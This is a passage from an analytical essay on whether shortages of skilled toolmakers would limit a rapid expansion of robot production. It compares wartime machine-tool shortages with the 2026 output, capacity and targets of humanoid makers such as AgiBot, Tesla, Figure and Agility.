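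The drones also tolerate imperfect work. Software corrects for small differences between motors by constantly adjusting the speed of each one. Many drones fly only one mission, so their parts don't need to last for years. And because a workshop has little tooling of its own to replace when the design changes, a team that has built 50 drones can start on a new version the next morning.

The workshops show that an expansion can begin without purpose-built factories if its suppliers already have them. But they aren't evidence that it will then grow unusually fast, since world output of these drones rose by only about a third a year. Denain and Rivière also expect propellers, and possibly chips, to run short eventually.

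Humanoids are a mixture of the two cases. Their cameras and batteries are plentiful, but they need far more precision reducers than manufacturers now make, and they have to carry loads for years without wearing out. A simpler robot could be more like a drone. Denain and Rivière point out that the most likely early uses, such as warehousing and light manufacturing, don't need very dexterous hands. A wheeled robot with standard arms and simple grippers would need fewer special parts, and workshops might be able to build the first few thousand.

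### What applies to robot factories

The wartime shortage of machine tools lasted a little under three years, from the first large orders in early 1940 to the end of 1942. In the earlier model of a delayed start, a three-year delay would postpone the first doubling of output from 4.5 years to between 5.8 and 7.5 years. The 5.8-year figure is the better comparison because wartime firms kept producing and expanding while they waited for tools.

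Three years may be an underestimate, because British and French orders had already roughly quadrupled the United States' capacity to make aircraft engines before the main American programme began. The official history estimates that these orders brought forward the peak of aircraft production by as much as a year.

The shortage ended partly because toolmakers expanded and firms found ways to use novices, and partly because the war programme needed only a certain number of factories, so demand for machine tools fell once those factories were equipped. An industrial explosion has no set number of factories. If the number of robot factories kept doubling, demand for machine tools would keep growing, so the supply of people able to build them would have to keep up or each machine would have to take less of their time.

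The country also began with a very large stock of equipment. Its metalworking plants had 896,000 machine tools at the start of 1940 and 1,518,000 at the end of 1944, so the pre-war stock was 59 per cent of the final one. Metalworking output in 1944 was 3.8 times its 1929 level, with only about 50 per cent more machines. The expansion therefore depended heavily on using machines more productively.

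Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, argues that American wartime production was no miracle, because the country already had raw materials, infrastructure and a large skilled workforce. Five million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941, so industry could hire without taking workers from other factories. The synthetic rubber industry, by contrast, started from almost nothing and took four years to build up, even with plenty of government money.

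Robot makers would also start with much of what they need, such as car plants, general-purpose machine tools and the machinists who run them, but they would be short of specialised equipment. The earlier estimate was that making 10 million humanoids a year would require 20 times as many gear-grinding machines within three years. The stock of centreless grinders rose less than fivefold in five years of war. Wartime planners weren't trying to multiply it by 20, so that increase isn't an upper limit, but it also doesn't show that 20-fold growth is possible.

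The best reason to expect a faster expansion this time is that the wartime one lacked more than toolmakers: *The Production Record* also describes an acute shortage of managers and engineers. The five leading airframe companies averaged 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later. One study it cites lists the time needed to build up management among the main limits on the expansion's speed. Charles Wilson, who chaired the Aircraft Production Board, also blamed management for a lag in March 1943, although the air forces blamed shortages of materials.

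Planning was slow at the national level too. Gropman notes that the government created its first mobilisation agency in August 1939 and its final supervisory one in May 1943. AI could do much of this work from the first day. It could design the dies, schedule the suppliers and send each machine tool to the plant ready to use it. It could also direct novices, so that skilled workers could stop supervising them and return to the toolroom.

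All of this could shorten the three years considerably, but some of the delay was physical. If a special machine takes six months to design and six to build, an AI that designs it in a week cuts the total from a year to a little over six months. To shorten the build time, the builders would need more skilled fitters, novices whom an AI could guide through the alignment, or robots that could do the alignment themselves.

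## What today's robot factories show

Humanoid robot makers are now setting up their own first factories, in peacetime and with much weaker AI than the forecasts assume. Their output is growing quickly. The Chinese company AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, or 43.1 per cent of the world market by one research firm's count, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That implies a world total for the half-year of:

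9,700 / 0.431 = about 22,500

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in all of 2025. If the two counts define "humanoid" roughly the same way, output is still doubling about every six months.

### Robots built, capacity and targets

A production line's stated capacity can be far larger than its output, and Tesla is the extreme case. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Tesla built a few dozen Optimus robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 and several hundred a week in August. Managers were aiming for more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in October that the company had installed most of a line that could make a million robots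 a year. At 400 robots a week, Tesla would be using about 2 per cent of that capacity.

Tesla's written quarterly update called this stage an "Early Ramp" and gave no production target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). By December, Musk expected Tesla to be building a useful Optimus at scale in late 2027, but he again gave no number (Hale, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, 2026).

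Agility's figures are easier to check, because it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026 and has to file accounts. In 2023 the company, then called Agility Robotics, expected its RoboFab plant to be able to make hundreds of robots in its first year and eventually more than 10,000 a year. In 2026 The Robot Report still put the plant's designed capacity at up to 10,000. But Agility had built only about ten of its new Digit 5 robots, and it sold no robots in the first half of 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

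Agility plans to deploy about 800 Digit 5s in 2027 and 7,000 by 2030, according to a company filing reported in Crowe (2026), *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*. Even if Agility meets these targets, RoboFab won't reach full capacity before 2030. The filing also casts doubt on Denain and Rivière's estimate that RoboFab makes 150 to 500 robots a year, unless Agility keeps most of them.

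Chinese companies make far more. Unitree shipped over 5,500 humanoids in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree soars on Shanghai market debut* (2026). Zhao's March 2026 brokerage note, *宇树科技 IPO 获受理，量产节奏加速*, reported that Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech all had production targets above 10,000 for the year. AgiBot nearly reached that number in the first half of the year. UBTech sold only 921 full-size humanoids in the same period, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026). It would have to sell about ten times as many in the second half to reach 10,000, though it could meet a production target without selling every robot it makes.

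Figure and 1X, which makes a humanoid robot for the home, are private companies and, as Crowe notes, haven't published their accounts. Their announcements call for some caution. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had publicised "end-to-end operations" at BMW, but a BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a single Figure robot was doing one limited task.

| Company | Robots made or sold | Stated capacity | Target |
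|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 20,000 made in total by September 2026 | — | More than 10,000 in 2026 |
| Unitree | Over 5,500 shipped in 2025 | — | More than 10,000 in 2026 |
| UBTech | 921 full-size humanoids sold in the first half of 2026 | — | More than 10,000 in 2026 |
| Tesla | Several hundred a week in August 2026 | 1 million a year, on a line not yet finished | More than 1,000 a week by the end of 2026 |
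| Figure | 1,000 of its current model by November 2026 | 12,000 a year | Suppliers able to support 100,000 robots within four years of March 2025 |
| Agility | About 10 of its new model | Up to 10,000 a year | About 800 of its new model in 2027 and 7,000 by 2030 |

### How long Figure took to set up production

Figure announced its BotQ factory in March 2025, according to The Robot Report's *Figure AI unveils BotQ high-volume humanoid manufacturing facility* (2025). By then, its teams had been working on a manufacturing process for about eight months and had finished designing Figure 03, the model with moulded and cast parts. The factory was making one robot a day around the start of 2026 and one an hour by April. It therefore took almost 18 months to reach one robot a day, and less than four more to increase that rate 24-fold.

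This fits the argument that setting up a factory is harder than running it. But Figure spent much of the 18 months designing the robot and writing factory software, the kinds of work AI could speed up most.

Figure paid for moulds before it was making robots in high volumes. In the earlier example of a robot with 200 moulded parts, moulding used fewer skilled hours than machining only after 3,000 robots. Figure had made just over 350 of its new model by April 2026, but it had chosen moulds more than a year earlier because it expected to sell many more. Companies in an industrial explosion would have even better reasons to expect large orders, so they would probably pay for tooling and deskilling well before reaching the break-even volume. The risk is that the design changes before they reach that volume. By November Figure had built its 1,000th Figure 03 and had already finished designing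 Figure 04, according to Koetsier's *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (2026).

Figure said the lack of an established supply chain was one of its biggest hurdles. Few firms make ready-built modules for humanoids, so it had to design the motors, sensors, battery pack and electronics itself. It assembles the actuators (the motor units that move the joints), hands, batteries and finished robots in its own factory, but buys many individual parts from suppliers. Those suppliers probably do much of the toolmaking, so a shortage of toolmakers might look to Figure like late or faulty parts.

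When it increased production, Figure found that the main challenge was improving yields and the time each step took, and it began with the quality of suppliers' parts. Its battery line passed 99.3 per cent of packs first time, while just over 80 per cent of complete robots passed. A complicated product can have a low yield even when its parts are good. If a robot had 22 subassemblies and each worked 99 per cent of the time, the share of robots with no faults would be:

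0.99²² = about 0.80

Figure set up a reliability team with ovens, actuator testers and failure-analysis equipment to find out why robots fail. It later built software that can trace many problems within minutes. AI could take over much of this diagnosis, which depends mainly on data from sensors and tests. Replacing the faulty part would still require manual work, but often not much skill.

Figure's later output was much lower than its best rate of one robot an hour. It made about 650 robots between April and early November, or roughly 100 a month. At its best rate, it could have made them in four months of 40-hour weeks. The company may have had too few buyers or slowed down to fix problems. Even around the clock, a line making one robot an hour would produce 8,760 a year, so the stated capacity of 12,000 needs a faster line or a second one.

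The redesign still cut costs. Koetsier reports that Figure 03 costs 90 per cent less than its predecessor. If costs fell by 20 per cent with each doubling of production, a fall that large would take about ten doublings. The 90 per cent figure comes from the company and may leave out the cost of the moulds, but it supports the earlier point that an early redesign can save a lot.

### Tesla's converted car line

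Tesla is testing one of the main ideas in the fast forecasts, making robots in a car plant. It stopped building its Model S and Model X in early May 2026 and began installing the Optimus line in their place. By late October, less than six months later, it had installed most of the new line. That is at the fast end of the six to ten months that Denain and Rivière give for converting an American plant. But Tesla must have designed the line and ordered much of the equipment before May.

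Getting the line to work will take longer. Musk told investors that reaching a million robots a year would probably take "a year, maybe longer", while Tesla worked through different configurations of the production design. Full output would then come about a year and a half after the last car. Kokotajlo forecasts that a conversion directed by superintelligence would reach a similar rate of production in six months.

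Lambert relays three reasons for the slow start: parts don't line up properly during assembly, suppliers struggle to maintain quality at higher volumes, and the robots' hands are fragile. Misaligned parts can come from a poor design, a worn mould or a badly adjusted fixture. A toolmaker or integrator would have to correct the mould or fixture, so a shortage of these workers might prolong some of Tesla's trouble. The fragile hands are mainly a design problem.

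Tesla moved workers and engineers to its robot programme from the old car line, and dozens more from the Model Y. An established carmaker can therefore start making robots without hiring an entirely new workforce. But a company that converted all its plants at once would have no other lines to take experienced people from.

### Starting from an existing product

Unitree had an easier start in humanoids than a company making its first robot would. By the end of 2025 it had shipped more than 33,000 four-legged robots, which use many of the same kinds of parts as humanoids. Its prospectus, *招股说明书* (2026), describes a system for developing and making core parts in-house. Xinhua lists motors, reducers and controllers among the parts Unitree has developed. Unitree probably did some of the skilled work on its humanoids years earlier, when it set up production of the four-legged robots.

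Unitree could also afford to pay more for skilled people. Zhao puts its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, at 59 per cent for the first three quarters of 2025. Unitree plans to use part of the money from its share sale to build a new manufacturing base.

The Chinese firms are the best evidence against an immediate bottleneck, because within a few years they have gone from making small batches of humanoids to making thousands a year. But China's integrators also have the most recent experience, and its robot companies are close to suppliers of motors, gears and moulds. A company in a country with fewer experienced integrators and nearby suppliers might not be able to grow as fast.

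AgiBot's comments to Global Times suggest that this growth still took a lot of organisation. The company described making a prototype, designing a robot for mass production, and setting up supply chains, quality control and maintenance as separate challenges.

### Robots on robot assembly lines

Denain and Rivière note that robot arms already help make other robots. Fanuc's plants used robots this way decades ago, although engineers still had to set up the production lines.

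Figure planned to put humanoids to work on its own production line during 2025. Supervised by people, they would assemble important components and carry parts between stations, so the company wouldn't have to install conveyors. In April 2026 Figure listed research, data collection, housework and commercial projects as uses for its new robots, but not assembly-line work. A few may work on the line anyway, but Figure evidently didn't need them to raise production to one robot an hour.

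Agility planned a simpler job for its humanoid robot, Digit. It would work alongside RoboFab's 500 workers, moving, loading and unloading totes (plastic storage boxes), much as it does for customers. Some of Tesla's robots work in its factories too, but only on specific programmed tasks in supervised areas.

All these jobs repeat many times a day. A humanoid that carries totes might replace a worker who needed little training, while the technicians who repair machines and set up new lines would be as busy as before.

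Robots can already be very good at repetitive factory jobs. Nexithon Technologies describes an eight-hour trial in which the G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error and cut the time for making a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. That helps production, but commissioning a new line is not repetitive work of this kind.

### What robots can do reliably

Epoch AI's review *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) assessed how well robots could do particular tasks without human control. It covers five industrial tasks and considers how often the robots succeeded, how fast they were, what they cost and whether they could cope with new objects and places.

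| Task | Best evidence by February 2026 | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place items of different weight and fragility | Amazon's Vulcan arm works at close to human speed; reliability in such warehouses is above 99% | In production use |
| Sort packages on a conveyor | A Figure humanoid achieved about 95% accuracy for an hour, at a quarter of a worker's speed | Validated in the laboratory |
| Connect cables inside a computer case | Robots can plug in accessible connectors, but none has tried the whole task | Significant limits in the laboratory |
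| Insert small objects precisely, such as keys | Several successes, usually 3 to 5 times slower than a person | Significant limits in the laboratory |
| Assemble unfamiliar flat-pack furniture | A robot can position planks, but a person drives the screws | Early research |

The ratings are lowest for the tasks most like setting up a production line. Assembling furniture, like assembling a special machine, involves different parts, several tools and a long series of steps. Plugging in cables in tight spaces resembles part of an electrician's or integrator's work.

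One encouraging result with cables comes from the Chinese battery maker CATL, which uses humanoids to plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs and claims that they are 99 per cent reliable and as fast as people. That might be good enough for wiring a factory if someone can find the mistakes. On a new line with 5,000 connections, a robot that got 1 per cent wrong would leave 50 faults.

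Robots in the review were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. This often doesn't matter in production, because a robot can work 20 hours a day and a company can buy more robots. It matters more in commissioning, where some steps have to wait for others. A job that takes a fitter one eight-hour day would take such a robot 24 to 80 hours, which is 1.2 to 4 days at 20 hours a day.

The biggest problem was that few demonstrations showed a robot applying a skill to new objects or places. Rivière and Denain found that most demonstrations used robots trained for one task in one setting. For example, the company Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of training data for most of the manipulation tasks on Benjie Holson's list, but its robots' success rate averaged only about 52 per cent.

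Nine hours of demonstrations is very little for a task that a factory repeats thousands of times. But in nine hours a person could do a 10-minute task 54 times, and most steps in commissioning a first line happen far fewer times than that. The demonstrator also has to know how to do the task, so training a robot this way takes up skilled workers' time at the start, as deskilling does.

Holson is more optimistic about how fast robots are improving. He says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he wildly underestimated what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected inserting a key to require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence did it with cameras alone after training on more demonstrations. Robots got through his list so quickly that a review from February 2026 may already be too pessimistic about some tasks.

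General AI models may also make robots better at unfamiliar work. Anthropic tested such models as supervisors of robot systems that turn camera images and instructions directly into arm movements. The supervisors still slightly worsened performance on tasks the robot system could do alone. But newer ones were better at recognising when a movement was about to fail, and the strongest helped robots with tasks they couldn't otherwise do. A robot in a first factory would need this ability, because nobody has demonstrated most of the work there.

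### Why low output may have little to do with toolmakers

Most humanoids still do little productive work. The founder of LinkerBot, a Chinese maker of robot hands, estimated that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that only a few thousand were actually working, according to Nexithon Technologies. Most of the rest were for entertainment. Unitree sells its humanoids mainly to universities and research institutions, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*.

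Helen Fang, an analyst at HSBC, gives a more favourable estimate for China in 2026, with about half of demand for humanoids coming from factories and a fifth from exhibitions and demonstrations. But a factory may buy a humanoid only to test it. Even GXO, a logistics company and Agility's best-known customer, hasn't yet made a return on its humanoids and expects to need another couple of years.

Because the robots have so few useful jobs, companies have had little reason to automate their factories or build many of them. They also haven't needed enough toolmakers to find out whether there is a shortage. If skilled labour were the main limit, robot makers would have many customers waiting for robots that already worked well. Instead, Agility has a large plant and an order for 1,000 robots that depends on Digit 5 meeting agreed specifications. Tesla uses most of the robots it builds for its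 own testing, training and data collection, and the version it intends to sell still has to pass stricter durability tests.

Better robots could change this quickly. If Digit 5 worked well enough for thousands of warehouses to want it, Agility would have to fill RoboFab and then build more plants, and its suppliers would need many more moulds and machine tools. The lack of a visible shortage today suggests that there are enough skilled workers to make tens of thousands of robots a year, but it is little evidence that there would be enough to make tens of millions.

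Today's companies also lack AI that can do every job a person can do remotely. With such AI, Figure might have designed its line in weeks, and Tesla could have had an expert adviser at every workstation. None of these companies has published how many hours of skilled work it took to set up a line, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining time would have gone to toolmaking and adjustment.

Tesla's next plant, in Texas, could provide a useful comparison with its line in California. Construction began at the end of March 2026, and most of the steel frame was up by September, according to *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026). The plant will house a second-generation line with a planned long-term capacity of 10 million robots a year. If Tesla commissions it with far fewer skilled hours per unit of capacity than the California line, that would be good evidence that the need for skilled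 work falls quickly after the first factory. But a second-generation line won't be an exact copy, so some of what Tesla's technicians learned in California may not apply.
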